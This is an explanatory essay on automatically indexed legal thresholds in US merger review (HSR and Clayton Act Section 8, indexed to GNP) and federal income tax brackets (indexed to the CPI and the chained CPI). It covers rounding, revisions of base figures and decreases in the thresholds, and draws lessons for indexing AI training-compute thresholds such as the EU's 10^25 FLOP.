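# Automatically indexed legal thresholds in merger review and tax law, and what they suggest for AI compute thresholds

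## What is an automatically indexed threshold?

A threshold is a number in a law that decides whether a duty, tax rate or exemption applies. Most thresholds stay where a legislature set them until someone with the authority to change them does so. An automatically indexed threshold changes at set intervals without a new vote or a new rule. In this practice, called indexing, the law names a measured quantity (the index), such as consumer prices or the size of the economy, and a formula that adjusts the threshold as the index changes.

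A well-known example comes from the Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act of 1976 (the HSR Act), which requires companies to notify the US government of certain large mergers and wait before closing them. The statute lists one cutoff for this requirement as $50 million. For 2026, that cutoff is $133.9 million, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026). It changes with gross national product (GNP), the value of what the country's residents produce in a year, without a vote in Congress on the new figure.

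The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in the computation. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that this figure changes only when regulators change it.

### The parts of an indexing clause

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, the antitrust statute to which the HSR Act added its notification rules, contains a short indexing clause. The section bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations once both exceed a certain size. The clause, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, sets two starting amounts, $10,000,000 and $1,000,000. The index is GNP, as determined by the Department of Commerce, and the base period, the earlier period used for comparison, is the year ending September 30, 1989. Both starting amounts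 rise or fall by the same percentage as GNP has since the base period. The amounts change as of October 1 each year, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must publish the new ones by January 31.

Congress included no rounding rule and almost no fallback rule to determine which number applies if the index is late, changed or discontinued. The words "or its successor" cover another department taking over from Commerce, but not a GNP figure that arrives late or that Commerce revises after the FTC has made its calculation. These gaps matter less because GNP is a published statistic, meaning that a named body issues it regularly, by a documented method, for general use.

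In January 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (2026) set the Section 8 amounts at $54,402,000 and $5,440,200, effective immediately. Those figures imply that GNP had reached 5.4402 times its base-period level. The agency published the HSR Act's thresholds the same day, but it rounded most amounts to the nearest $100,000 and made them effective a month later. Both laws originally included a $10 million amount indexed to GNP, but the HSR Act's is now $26.8 million, about half of Section 8's, because the HSR Act measures growth from a later base period.

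Private contracts raise the same drafting problems, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the US Consumer Price Index (CPI), has written guidance on them. *Writing an escalation contract using the Consumer Price Index* (Crawford and Stewart, 2012) explains that a lease that raises the rent with "the Consumer Price Index" does not identify a number, because the bureau publishes thousands of CPIs every month for different places, populations and goods. The bureau's *How to Use the Consumer Price Index for Escalation* advises parties to name the exact series, the reference period and the frequency of adjustment, to consider a cap or a floor, and to provide for revisions (later changes to published values). It warns against using seasonally adjusted figures, which the bureau may revise for up to five years. Crawford and Stewart give a similar warning about the chained CPI, which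 accounts for shoppers switching between goods as prices change.

The scale of an index can also change. In 1988 the bureau began setting the 1982–84 price level to 100 instead of the 1967 level. Percentage changes stayed the same, apart from rounding, but a contract that quoted a raw index level would have immediately become wrong.

The arithmetic underneath all of these clauses is one line:

new amount = original amount × current index ÷ base index

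Suppose a law applies to sales above $1,000,000, and the index stood at 100 in the base period. When the index reaches 124, the threshold becomes $1,000,000 × 124 ÷ 100, or $1,240,000. If the index reaches 128 a year later, the threshold becomes $1,280,000. Statutes often express the same calculation as a percentage increase. Because 124 is 24 percent above 100, the original $1,000,000 rises by 24 percent to $1,240,000.

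Rounding can stop a threshold from adjusting. Suppose the same law rounds to the nearest $100,000. An official who works from the original amount each time gets $1,200,000 in the first year and $1,300,000 in the second. An official who starts from last year's rounded figure gets $1,200,000 × 128 ÷ 124 in the second year, or about $1,239,000, which rounds down to $1,200,000. The threshold then stays at $1,200,000 as long as the index grows by less than about 4 percent a year. A fixed base period avoids this. It also makes the official's calculation purely ministerial, meaning that the law prescribes it in full and it requires no judgment.

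### What the index holds constant

The choice of index depends on what the legislature wants to keep constant. A price index preserves the threshold's real value, so the amount buys the same quantity of goods as when the law began. An index of the economy's size, such as GNP in current prices, keeps the threshold at the same fraction of national output. When real output grows, a threshold tied to GNP rises faster than one tied to prices. If prices and real output each rise by half, GNP in current prices reaches 2.25 times its old level. The invented $1,000,000 threshold then becomes $1,500,000 under a price index and $2,250,000 under GNP, so the law covers a $2 million sale under the price index but not under GNP.

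Congress has used both indexes in a single fee schedule. Companies that report a merger pay a fee that depends on the size of the deal. The deal sizes that separate the fee bands follow GNP and the fees follow the CPI, both measured from the year ending September 30, 2022. By 2026, the Federal Trade Commission had raised the $500 million boundary to $586.9 million, up about 17 percent, and the top fee from $2,250,000 to $2,460,000, up about 9 percent. A shrinking GNP would lower the boundaries, but falling prices would not lower the fees, because the fees follow only the "percentage increase, if any".

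Amounts can also be indexed to wages. *Legislating for Good Times and Bad* (Kamin 2017) describes how Social Security, the US public pension system, uses average wages to set a worker's initial benefit and prices to raise it after retirement. New retirees' benefits therefore keep up with the earnings of people still working, while existing retirees' benefits keep up with prices. Both rules preserve "current policy" in some sense. Shaviro (2017), in *The More It Changes, the More It Stays the Same?*, argues that working out which policy one wants to perpetuate can be surprisingly hard, and designing the formula carefully does not settle that question.

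### Compute thresholds and algorithmic progress

Training an AI model means exposing it to a great deal of data while a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers. The arithmetic this takes is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, not its speed. A compute threshold is a legal cutoff stated as such a total, and the EU's is 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. About 53,000 of them would need that week to reach the EU threshold. Compute thresholds appeal to regulators because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and because developers can estimate the total before training starts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a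 law journal article, notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and that most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage, while the EU also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

The meaning of a fixed FLOP count also changes over time, because researchers keep finding better model designs and training methods that reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Estimates of this algorithmic progress range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction per year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). Even at threefold, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in one year would take about a ninth of that two years later, so a model as capable as those the law was meant to cover would fall below the threshold. Inflation changes the meaning of a dollar figure in a similar way, so people propose the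 same remedy, indexing. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes proposals to write thresholds in "effective compute", for instance 10^25 FLOP at 2023 levels of efficiency, much like 2023 dollars. Heim and Koessler mention an alternative, a threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the current highest-compute model. Effective compute would hold capability constant, much as a price index holds purchasing power constant, while the peg to the largest model would hold relative position constant, much as indexing to GNP does. But effective compute is a disputed technical quantity, meaning that competent experts estimate it differently because they disagree about its definition, data or model.

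### A new statute, a new rule or a formula

A legislature can always change a threshold by passing a new law. This lets it choose any number and lets voters know whom to hold responsible, but it is slow. Kamin uses the term "policy drift" for policies that stay in place after conditions have changed enough to justify an update, and traces it to Congress's crowded agenda and the many points at which a bill can be blocked. A Brookings summary of the argument (2016) gives the example of the 2009 stimulus, after which Congress did little beyond continuing some expiring provisions, even though the recession proved much deeper than forecasters had predicted. Writing a reminder into the statute may not prevent drift either. In 2003 Congress required a formal warning whenever the trustees of Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, projected in two consecutive reports that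 general revenue would soon finance at least 45 percent of the program. This requirement triggered a warning every year from 2007 to 2013, but no direct legislation followed.

Kamin argues that letting inflation erode a fixed threshold changes the law, so inaction is not necessarily the cautious choice. If Congress sets a sum in dollars and inflation is higher than anyone expected, the law does something Congress did not intend, and leaving it alone protects nobody's settled expectations. This seems right for money, but it applies to compute only if we know what the original number was for.

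Congress can instead let an agency set the number, since its staff know the subject and can weigh evidence that no one foresaw. The EU similarly delegated its compute threshold to the European Commission. Delegation saves less time than it seems to, because a US agency must usually publish a draft, take comments, respond to them, pass White House review and then defend the rule in court. Kamin cites a considerable literature on how long that takes. Congress can shorten the wait by authorizing rules that take effect before public comment, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests. Delegation also reduces accountability, because unelected officials choose the number, although Congress and the courts retain some checks on them.

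A formula is the quickest and most predictable of the three. Companies can forecast next year's merger threshold from the GNP figures, and the arithmetic leaves little to litigate. But Congress has to choose a suitable metric and the right response in advance, and the formula then adjusts only to changes in its index. In Kamin's example, a carbon tax rate could adjust automatically to the amount of carbon people use, but no formula can incorporate new research on how strongly the climate responds to emissions.

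It is not settled whether compute thresholds should rise or fall over time. Heim and Koessler would lower the threshold to keep pace with algorithmic progress, but they also see reasons to raise it, since large models may turn out to pose limited risk, or cheaper computing may put startups and academics above it. They conclude that regulators should keep the power to override a threshold even if it adjusts automatically.

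Accountability under a formula is harder to judge. Elected representatives wrote the formula, but years later no one decides the number, and critics complain that a past legislature has entrenched its preferences. Kamin replies that every option entrenches something, since doing nothing entrenches drift, and that Congress can repeal a formula through the same process it used to enact it. This reply is convincing about Congress's legal power to change the formula but less convincing about whether anyone will consider using it, because when the number changes without a vote, nobody has an occasion to ask whether it is still the right one.

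Politicians may favor indexing because it spares them a vote. In *Automatic Government*, the political scientist R. Kent Weaver (1988) asks why programs making up more than a third of the federal budget had indexing provisions by then, although indexing seems to work against the people who enact it. A legislator who votes for higher Social Security benefits in an election year can claim credit for them, and indexing tends to take such votes off the agenda. Weaver followed the debates over Social Security, food stamps, congressional pay, dairy price supports, the minimum wage and income tax brackets, and concluded that politicians often gave up the credit because they cared even more about avoiding blame. A congressional pay raise set by formula, for example, has no sponsor for an opponent to attack.

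Blame avoidance also influenced how indexing worked after Congress adopted it, and according to Weaver, the effects varied substantially between programs. In *Setting and Firing Policy Triggers*, Weaver (1989) added two more motives, reducing conflict and binding future policymakers, and warned that automatic triggers often make policy harmfully rigid and politicize statistics. When a statistic automatically changes payments or legal duties, anyone who wants a different outcome has a reason to dispute how it is calculated.

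## How does the US merger notification threshold adjust itself?

The merger thresholds adjust under a formula that Congress wrote in 1990 for the thresholds in Section 8 of the Clayton Act, the rule against serving on the boards of two competing corporations. Congress referred back to that formula to index the HSR Act's thresholds in 2000 and the deal sizes that separate the filing-fee bands in 2022.

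### How the clause reached merger law

Before 1990, Section 8 covered corporations with a net worth above $1 million. The *Antitrust Amendments Act of 1990* raised that figure to $10 million, exempted companies whose competing sales were below $1 million, and tied both amounts to GNP. The act also raised the maximum fine for a corporation that breaks the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels and monopolies, from $1 million to $10 million, but did not index the fine.

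The original clause required the FTC to publish the new amounts by October 30 each year. The U.S. Congress, in *Public Law 103-203* (1993), changed the date to January 31. Congress called the one-sentence act a technical amendment and stated no reason in it. The timing suggests that Congress moved the deadline because the FTC would not have had the data by October 30. The year that the formula measures ends on September 30. The Commerce Department publishes its first estimate of July–September output only around the end of October, and it usually needs another month for GNP because income from abroad takes longer to count. The 1993 deadline had already passed when both houses finished passing the amendment on November 22 of that year.

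The merger notification threshold was not indexed for its first 24 years. Under the 1976 law, a purchase counted if it would leave the buyer with 15 percent of the other company's voting securities or assets, or with more than $15 million worth of them. Consumer prices roughly tripled between 1976 and 2000, so $15 million in 1976 was equivalent to about $45 million in 2000. Congress raised the threshold to $50 million that year, which roughly matched the rise in prices but was far less than the growth in GNP, which had increased more than fivefold.

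The new indexing rule changed several times that autumn, as the *Congressional Record* (2000) shows. The Senate Judiciary Committee's version would have adjusted the $50 million figure every year from 2005, "in the same manner" as Section 8, and rounded it to the nearest $1 million. It named no base period of its own, and Section 8 measures growth from fiscal 1989 (the US government's fiscal years end on September 30), so a literal reader could have applied about fifteen years of growth to a figure Congress had just picked. The version the Senate passed on October 19 avoided this by naming fiscal 2001 as the base. It also extended indexing to the tests of company size and adjusted the amounts only every third year. The law Congress enacted in December returned to yearly adjustment and moved the base to fiscal 2003. The $50 million cutoff took effect in February 2001, so the threshold never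 reflected the growth between then and fiscal 2003.

Congress did not explain in either law why it preferred GNP to a price index, and the Senate passed the 2000 bill by unanimous consent, without debate. The drafters probably chose GNP for mergers because the Clayton Act already contained a working GNP clause, but that does not explain why Congress chose GNP for the earlier clause in 1990. An index of total output makes some sense for a law about corporate size, since a company's importance depends partly on the size of the economy around it. GNP was also the headline measure of the US economy in 1990. The Commerce Department switched its emphasis in 1991 to gross domestic product (GDP), which counts output within the country's borders, but Congress kept GNP in 2000 and 2022.

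The HSR Act's penalty for failing to notify is tied to prices, whereas its notification threshold is tied to GNP. The penalty started at $10,000 a day, and an annotated edition of the U.S. Code's *Premerger notification and waiting period* records its increase to $11,000 in 1996 under a general law that adjusts civil penalties for inflation.

### The 2026 adjustment, step by step

The main threshold, now $133.9 million, is one of four amounts that determine whether a company must notify the government of a purchase. In 2026 a buyer must notify if the purchase would leave it holding more than $535.5 million of the other company's shares and assets. If the holding would be worth between $133.9 million and $535.5 million, the buyer must notify only if one company has sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other has at least $26.8 million. (When the larger company buys a smaller one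 outside manufacturing, only assets count toward the smaller company's $26.8 million.) Congress originally set these amounts at $200 million, $50 million, $100 million and $10 million, and all four are indexed to GNP.

The FTC scales each original amount by the growth in gross national product (GNP) since the base period, using figures from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Economic Analysis. The 2026 adjustment uses GNP for the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2025.

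This reading of the law is sensible, though not quite literal. In the notification clause, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, Congress told the FTC to adjust the thresholds for each fiscal year beginning after September 30, 2004, to reflect GNP "for such fiscal year". Read literally, the clause would make the threshold for the year that began in October 2025 depend on GNP for that same year, which nobody could know until the year was over. The clause is workable because it cross-references Section 8, which uses GNP for "the year then ended".

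The commissioners then vote to publish the result, although it contains nothing for them to dispute. In one typical year, the Federal Trade Commission reported a 5–0 vote on the Section 8 notice. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, prints the notices, and the HSR thresholds take effect 30 days later. The first HSR notice appeared on January 31, 2005, the last permitted day, according to Justia's *Federal Trade Commission January 31, 2005* (2005), a listing of that day's notices. That notice raised the main threshold from $50 million to $53.1 million.

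The schedule makes the thresholds lag behind the economy. The 2026 thresholds took effect in February and remain in force until the next set replaces them about a year later. By then, companies will be applying thresholds based on economic output from more than sixteen months earlier.

Some deals are pending when the threshold changes each February. According to guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (2025), the threshold in force when a deal closes determines whether the parties must notify. In the agency's example, the parties to a $122 million deal did not have to report it if they closed on or after February 21, 2025, when the threshold rose from $119.5 million to $126.4 million. By the same rule, a $130 million deal required notice if it closed in January 2026 but not if it closed that March. The filing fee instead depends on the fee schedule in force when the waiting period begins,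 which is usually the day the parties file.

The FTC's regulations, known as the HSR rules, still contain the original amounts. A rule refers to "$50 million (as adjusted)", and the reader looks up the current figure in the latest notice. The FTC can therefore change every such amount by publishing one table, without amending the rules. The 2026 table includes amounts that are not in the statute's notification test, such as $500 million (now $1.339 billion) and $1 billion (now $2.678 billion).

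The words "as adjusted" also determine which thresholds apply to a buyer who acquires shares in stages. In another of the agency's examples, a buyer files on January 28, 2025, to acquire $127 million of a company's voting securities and will close after the February change. The buyer files for the $126.4 million threshold and has a year from the end of the waiting period to cross that amount, even if the threshold rises in the meantime. For five years the buyer can then keep buying without a new filing, up to "$100 million (as adjusted)". That ceiling rises each year, and went from $252.9 million in 2025 to $267.8 million in 2026. The FTC needs no transitional rules for either threshold.

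### Working backwards to GNP

The Federal Trade Commission publishes the adjusted amounts without the GNP figures or the ratio used to calculate them, but readers can estimate the ratio from the rounded amounts. The main threshold of $133.9 million was between $133.85 million and $133.95 million before rounding, and dividing by the original $50 million gives a ratio between 2.677 and 2.679. Other entries in the 2026 notice narrow this range. The original $100 million became $267.8 million, so the ratio is at least 2.6775. The original $110 million became $294.5 million, so it is at most about 2.6777. Every other entry is consistent with that range.

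Bureau of Economic Analysis data are consistent with this. GNP was roughly $11.6 trillion at an annual rate in the third quarter of 2003 and $31.1 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, a ratio of about 2.68. Averages over the full fiscal years give nearly the same ratio, so this comparison alone cannot show whether the FTC uses quarterly or fiscal-year figures.

The FTC appears to read GNP "for the year" ending September 30 as the annual rate in the quarter that ends on that date, rather than as output over the whole fiscal year. The two readings give clearly different results in years with unusual growth. In 2022 the main threshold rose 9.8 percent, from $92 million to $101 million. Output in July–September 2021 was nearly 10 percent higher than in the same quarter of 2020, but output averaged over fiscal 2021 was only 6 to 7 percent higher than in fiscal 2020, when the pandemic closed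 much of the economy.

The fees follow the same pattern. The consumer price index rose 9.4 percent, from 296.8 in September 2022 to 324.8 in September 2025. Applying that increase to the original fees and rounding to the nearest $5,000, as the law requires, reproduces all six fees for 2026. If the FTC had compared average prices over the two fiscal years, the increase would have been about 11 percent and the top fee would be about $2.5 million instead of $2.46 million. The difference is small, but the calculation involves some discretion because the statute allows at least two readings of the price level "for the year."

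Congress also added rules to the fee clause that it did not apply to the thresholds. The rounding rule makes small fees move in jumps. The lowest fee stayed at $30,000 in 2025, when the calculation gave about $31,900, and rose to $35,000 in 2026, when the calculation gave about $32,800. A 9 percent rise in prices since 2022 therefore produced a 17 percent rise in the fee. Congress also told the FTC to leave the fees alone if the increase is less than 1 percent, presumably to avoid trivial changes. But the clause measures the increase from 2022, not from the previous year, so the exception will not apply again unless prices fall almost back to their 2022 level.

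### The base figure can change too

The Section 8 amounts, the merger thresholds and the fee bands follow the same GNP series from different base periods, so they should all have risen by the same percentage between the 2025 and 2026 notices. The table gives the ratios calculated from the published amounts, with the ranges that rounding allows. The 2025 figures for the merger thresholds and fee bands come from the Federal Trade Commission's 2025 notice.

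| Amounts | Base period | GNP ratio, 2025 | GNP ratio, 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 8 | Fiscal 1989 | 5.1380 | 5.4402 | 5.88% |
| Merger thresholds | Fiscal 2003 | 2.5288–2.5290 | 2.6775–2.6777 | 5.87–5.89% |
| Fee bands | Fiscal 2022 | 1.1109–1.1111 | 1.1737–1.1738 | 5.63–5.66% |

The fee bands rose by about 0.2 percentage points less than the others, and rounding cannot explain it. The algebra leaves few suspects. The change in a threshold from one year to the next is

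new amount ÷ old amount = (new GNP ÷ old GNP) × (base GNP used last year ÷ base GNP used this year)

If the base figure stays the same, the last term is 1. The first term is the same for every row, assuming that the FTC uses one GNP figure throughout each notice. So at least one of the base figures must have changed. The simplest explanation is that the GNP figure for 2022 was about 0.2 percent higher in the FTC's 2026 calculation than in its 2025 one. This fits the Bureau of Economic Analysis's annual update of September 2025, which came between the two calculations and revised the figures from 2020 onward. Those figures include the base for the fee bands but not the bases for the other two.

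Congress named a base period but left the figure for that period open to revision, so a threshold can move when statisticians revise past data. The effect on the dollar amounts is trivial. With an unrevised base, the fee boundary that began at $500 million would now be about $588.2 million instead of $586.9 million.

Writing the base number into the statute would prevent this but create a worse problem. Statisticians sometimes change what GNP includes, and dividing a new figure by an old one then mixes two definitions. Something like this seems to have happened in 2014. The previous summer, the Bureau of Economic Analysis had begun to count research and development as investment, which raised measured output by 3 percent or a little more, in past years as well as current ones. The main merger threshold then jumped by 7 percent, from $70.9 million to $75.9 million, while the Section 8 amounts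 rose by less than 4 percent. A year later the merger threshold rose only to $76.3 million, although the economy had grown at an ordinary pace. One would expect this pattern if the FTC had divided a GNP figure on the new definition by a 2003 figure on the old one, and then updated the 2003 figure the following year. If so, the 2014 threshold was more than $2 million too high, and some companies did not have to report deals that a consistent calculation would have covered.

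### The decreases of 2010 and 2021

The Section 8 clause in the U.S. Code applies to decreases in GNP as well as increases, and the main merger threshold has fallen twice.

The threshold first fell after the financial crisis. It had reached $65.2 million in 2009, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Antitrust Trade Regulation Alert* (2009), a law firm's note to clients. In 2010 it dropped to $63.4 million. A year later it rose above its 2009 level, when the FTC raised it to $66 million, as Eggerton reported in *FTC Ups Threshhold for Merger Reviews*.

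The recession explains only part of that drop. The merger threshold fell by 2.8 percent, but the larger Section 8 amount fell by only 1.2 percent, from $26,161,000 to $25,841,000, although both were tied to the same GNP. The difference again comes from the base periods, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis had published a major revision of its historical figures in July 2009.

The thresholds themselves show that past GNP figures have been revised. Dividing the Section 8 ratio by the merger ratio cancels current GNP and leaves the GNP of fiscal 2003 divided by that of fiscal 1989, which should stay constant unless the figures for those years are revised. In 2009 the result was about 2.006 (2.6161 ÷ 1.304). Competition Policy International's *FTC Announces New Thresholds for 2020* lists a Section 8 amount of $38,204,000 and a merger threshold of $94 million, which give about 2.032. The 2026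 figures give 2.032 again. Between 2009 and 2020, then, statisticians raised GNP for 2003 relative to 1989 by a little over 1 percent, which is worth about $1.7 million on the main merger threshold at today's level.

The pandemic caused the second fall, from $94 million to $92 million in 2021. This time the Section 8 amount fell by the same proportion, just over 2 percent, so revisions played no visible part. The drop was about twice as large as it would have been if the FTC had compared full fiscal years instead of single summer quarters. Average output over fiscal 2020 was only about 1 percent lower than the year before, because the first few months came before the pandemic. Comparing single quarters also made the rebound larger, so the threshold fell by 2 percent and then rose by almost 10 percent.

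Neither decrease resulted from a decision about merger policy. In early 2021 a $93 million deal became reportable because the economy had shrunk, although nobody had argued that deals of that size had become more dangerous to competition. This is defensible under the formula, since a $93 million company is a slightly larger part of a smaller economy. But a legislature that does not want its notification duty to expand during a recession needs to say so, as Congress did for the fees.

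### GNP against consumer prices

Indexing the threshold to consumer prices would have prevented only one of the two decreases. Consumer prices fell by 1.3 percent in the year to September 2009, so the threshold would still have dropped in 2010. They rose by 1.4 percent in the year to September 2020, so it would have risen in 2021.

The choice of index matters much more over the long run, because real output keeps growing, partly through a growing population. From September 2003 to September 2025, consumer prices rose by about 75 percent and GNP rose by 168 percent, so the main threshold has risen by about half in real terms since its base period (2.68 ÷ 1.75 ≈ 1.53). If Congress had tied the original $50 million to consumer prices, the cutoff in 2026 would be about $88 million.

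The threshold has grown by an average of about 4.6 percent a year since the base period, while consumer prices have grown by about 2.6 percent. In the latest adjustment, the figures were 5.9 percent and 3.0 percent. The gap is small in any one year, but it compounds. A $100 million purchase, twice the threshold Congress set in 2000, has been below the threshold since 2022. If the threshold were indexed to consumer prices, that purchase would still be well above it.

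## How do tax brackets follow inflation?

Federal income tax brackets follow consumer prices, and Congress wrote a much more detailed clause for them than for the merger thresholds. Section 1(f) of the tax statute, in GovInfo's *Internal Revenue Code*, specifies the price index, the months to average, the rounding and which version of the data to use. Its heading describes these as "adjustments in tax tables so that inflation will not result in tax increases".

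### Bracket creep

A progressive income tax charges higher rates on higher slices of income. Suppose a tax takes 10 percent of the first $20,000 and 30 percent of everything above that. Someone who earns $40,000 pays $2,000 on the first slice and $6,000 on the second, or 20 percent of their income in total.

Suppose prices rise by 10 percent and so does this worker's pay, to $44,000. The raise only keeps up with prices, but all of it falls in the 30 percent slice. The tax rises to $9,200, or 20.9 percent of income. Take-home pay rises from $32,000 to $34,800, but the worker needs $35,200 to buy the same goods as before. If the threshold had risen with prices to $22,000, the tax would have been $8,800, still 20 percent of income.

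This is bracket creep, which occurs whenever inflation moves a larger share of the same real income above a fixed threshold. CBS News' *IRS releases income tax brackets and standard deductions for 2026* describes it as inflation pushing people into higher brackets, but the worker in the example stayed in the same bracket. Prices rose 10 percent and the worker's tax rose 15 percent, so the government gained real revenue without anyone voting for a tax increase.

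### The 1981 act

Inflation made this a serious political issue by the end of the 1970s. Annual inflation peaked at 13 percent in the early 1980s, according to McClelland's *What is the inflation adjustment for taxes in 2023?*, and the income tax then had more than a dozen narrow brackets, with rates from 14 to 70 percent. Congress passed several tax cuts in the 1970s that gave back much of the extra revenue, but it chose who received them, and its members could present giving back the revenue as generosity.

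The Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981 cut rates in stages and indexed the brackets to inflation starting in 1985, after the last cut had taken effect. President Reagan's original plan did not include indexing. Senator William Armstrong, a Colorado Republican, championed it in the Senate, and the version of the bill that Reagan's allies passed in the House also included it.

Opponents objected mainly to the lost revenue. As the deficit grew very large, some Democrats tried to repeal or delay indexing before 1985, and Reagan threatened a veto. Opponents also argued that Congress should keep deciding when to cut taxes and for whom, and that bracket creep helps stabilize the economy by collecting more tax when prices are rising quickly. Some critics added that indexing weakens the will to stop inflation by making it easier to live with.

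The argument that indexing takes away Congress's discretion is weaker than it looks, because Congress can still vote to raise or cut taxes. It lost only the ability to let inflation raise them without a vote. This also complicates Weaver's finding that politicians index to avoid blame, since indexing tax brackets ended a tax increase for which nobody had to take the blame.

### The formula in section 1(f)

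By December 15 each year, the Secretary of the Treasury must prescribe new tax tables for the following year. In practice, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) publishes them in October or November in a document called a revenue procedure. The new tables change the dollar amounts but not the tax rates.

The index for a given year averages prices over the 12 months ending August 31, so the 2026 brackets use prices from September 2024 through August 2025. Averaging smooths out unusual months, unlike the FTC's method, which appears to use a single quarter of GNP. Averaging also adds to the delay, because the middle of that window comes about 16 months before the middle of 2026. When inflation speeds up, this delay makes the brackets lag behind prices. In 2022, consumer prices rose by 8 percent, but the brackets rose by only about 3 percent. The brackets then rose by about 7 percent in 2023.

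The current seven-rate tables are in section 1(j), which Congress added in 2017 with original amounts for 2018. The base period for most of its thresholds is the 12 months that ended in August 2017. The adjustment is the percentage "(if any)" by which the index exceeds its base-period level. Falling prices could therefore lower a threshold from one year to the next, but never below its original amount.

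The increase is then rounded down to a multiple of $50 for most taxpayers and $25 for married people who file separately. Section 1(j) extends the $25 rule to single people, which keeps their thresholds at exactly half of a couple's in most brackets. Rounding down always favors the government, but it lowers each threshold by less than $50, and the shortfall doesn't build up from year to year because the base period is fixed.

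For example, the 32 percent bracket for single people originally started at $157,500. The IRS publishes the adjusted thresholds without the index ratio, but together they imply a ratio between 1.28121 and 1.28125, so the index had risen by about 28.12 percent since the base period. An increase of that size on $157,500 is about $44,290, which rounds down to $44,275. Adding this to the original amount gives $201,775, the threshold the IRS published for 2026.

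The 2027 adjustment raised most amounts by about 3.2 percent. ABC News' *IRS raises 2027 standard deduction and child tax credit* (2026) calculates that a married couple earning $100,000 who take the standard deduction, a flat amount of untaxed income, would owe $7,504 in 2027, down from $7,640 in 2026. If their pay instead rose by 3.2 percent, to $103,200, they would owe $7,888, or 7.64 percent of their income, the same share as in 2026. They would owe $136 more if the 2026 amounts had stayed in place.

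### Errors in the 2026 tables

The IRS made mistakes in 2025 even though the calculation requires no judgment. Particle.news' *IRS Updates 2026 Inflation-Indexed Tax Guidance, Corrects Tables and Credits* reported that the agency had corrected the 24 percent bracket for heads of household, who are mostly single parents. Current Federal Tax Developments' *2026 Inflation Adjustments for Tax Professionals* reproduces the October 9 figures, in which that bracket ended at $201,775 but the next one began at $201,750. The corrected tables, in the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2025-32* (2025), use $201,750 for both.

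The likely cause is the rounding rule. Heads of household start from the same $157,500 as single people, but their increase rounds down to a multiple of $50, which gives $44,250 instead of the $44,275 for single people. Someone seems to have copied the figure for single people into the wrong table. This could have changed a taxpayer's bill by at most $2, the difference between the 24 and 32 percent rates on $25.

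Current Federal Tax Developments' *Technical Revisions to Revenue Procedure 2025-32* (2025) lists two more corrections, both dated October 17. The IRS changed one income limit for the earned income tax credit, which supplements the pay of low-income workers, from $70,224 to $70,244. It also raised the amount of low-income housing credits that a state can award from $3.05 to $3.416 per resident. The new figure is exactly 12 percent higher, which matches an increase that Congress had enacted that July and the IRS had left out. For a state of 10 million people, the omission would have reduced the available credits by $3.66 million.

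These errors all came from special cases and recent amendments, not from the index, and outsiders could find them because the method and the data are public. Thomson Reuters calculated nearly 250 of the 2026 amounts from the published price data, although its own list mistakenly ended the 12 percent bracket for single people at $48,475, the 2025 figure.

### From the ordinary CPI to the chained CPI

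From 1985 through 2017, the brackets followed the ordinary CPI for urban consumers. This index tracks the cost of a basket of goods whose proportions stay fixed between updates, so it misses what people save by switching to something cheaper. The FRED Blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis gives the example of shoppers who buy turkey instead of chicken when chicken becomes more expensive.

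With invented numbers, suppose a household buys 10 pounds of each at $4 a pound, and chicken then rises to $5. The fixed basket goes from $80 to $90, an increase of 12.5 percent. But the household now buys 5 pounds of chicken and 15 pounds of turkey, so chicken's share of its spending falls from 50 percent to about 29 percent. The chained CPI uses the average of the two shares, about 40 percent, as the weight on the price change:

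1.25^0.40 ≈ 1.09

By this measure, prices rose about 9 percent. The difference is much smaller in real data because most prices diverge less.

Official concern about the ordinary index goes back to the Boskin Commission, five economists led by Michael Boskin of Stanford whom the Senate Finance Committee appointed in 1995. Their final report, in December 1996, concluded that the CPI overstated the rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year (plausible range 0.8 to 1.6). They attributed 0.4 points to substitution between goods, 0.1 to shoppers moving to discount stores, and 0.6 to new products and better quality. They estimated that, if nothing changed, the overstatement would add about $148 billion to the federal deficit in 2006 because it raised benefits and lowered taxes.

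The largest component was also the most contested, because measuring the value of a better television or a new drug takes a lot of judgment. Economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics replied that the evidence covered only some kinds of goods and that the CPI already adjusted for many changes in quality. The case for correcting for substitution was stronger. In 1999 the bureau changed its formula to allow for substitution within narrow categories, such as between types of apples. In 2002 it began publishing the chained CPI, which also allows for substitution between categories, an effect the commission had put at only 0.15 percentage points a year.

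The chained CPI therefore fixes a small part of the problem that the commission described. The Congressional Budget Office, or CBO, notes that neither index fully accounts for better quality, new products or changes in where people shop. Some also objected to the switch because poorer households may have less room to substitute, since many already buy the cheapest option, and because a single national index is a poor measure of any one household's costs. The chained CPI is also revised after it is first published, which makes it awkward to use for a tax table.

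Congress adopted the chained Consumer Price Index for taxes in the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017. Accuracy was one reason. Another, according to Kiplinger's *How "Stealth Tax Hikes" Can Cost You Money Each Year*, was that Republicans in Congress needed to reduce the bill's ten-year cost, and slower indexing helped do that. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which prepares Congress's official revenue estimates, estimated that the switch would raise about $134 billion over ten years. The switch was permanent, while most of the bill's tax cuts for individuals were due to expire after 2025.

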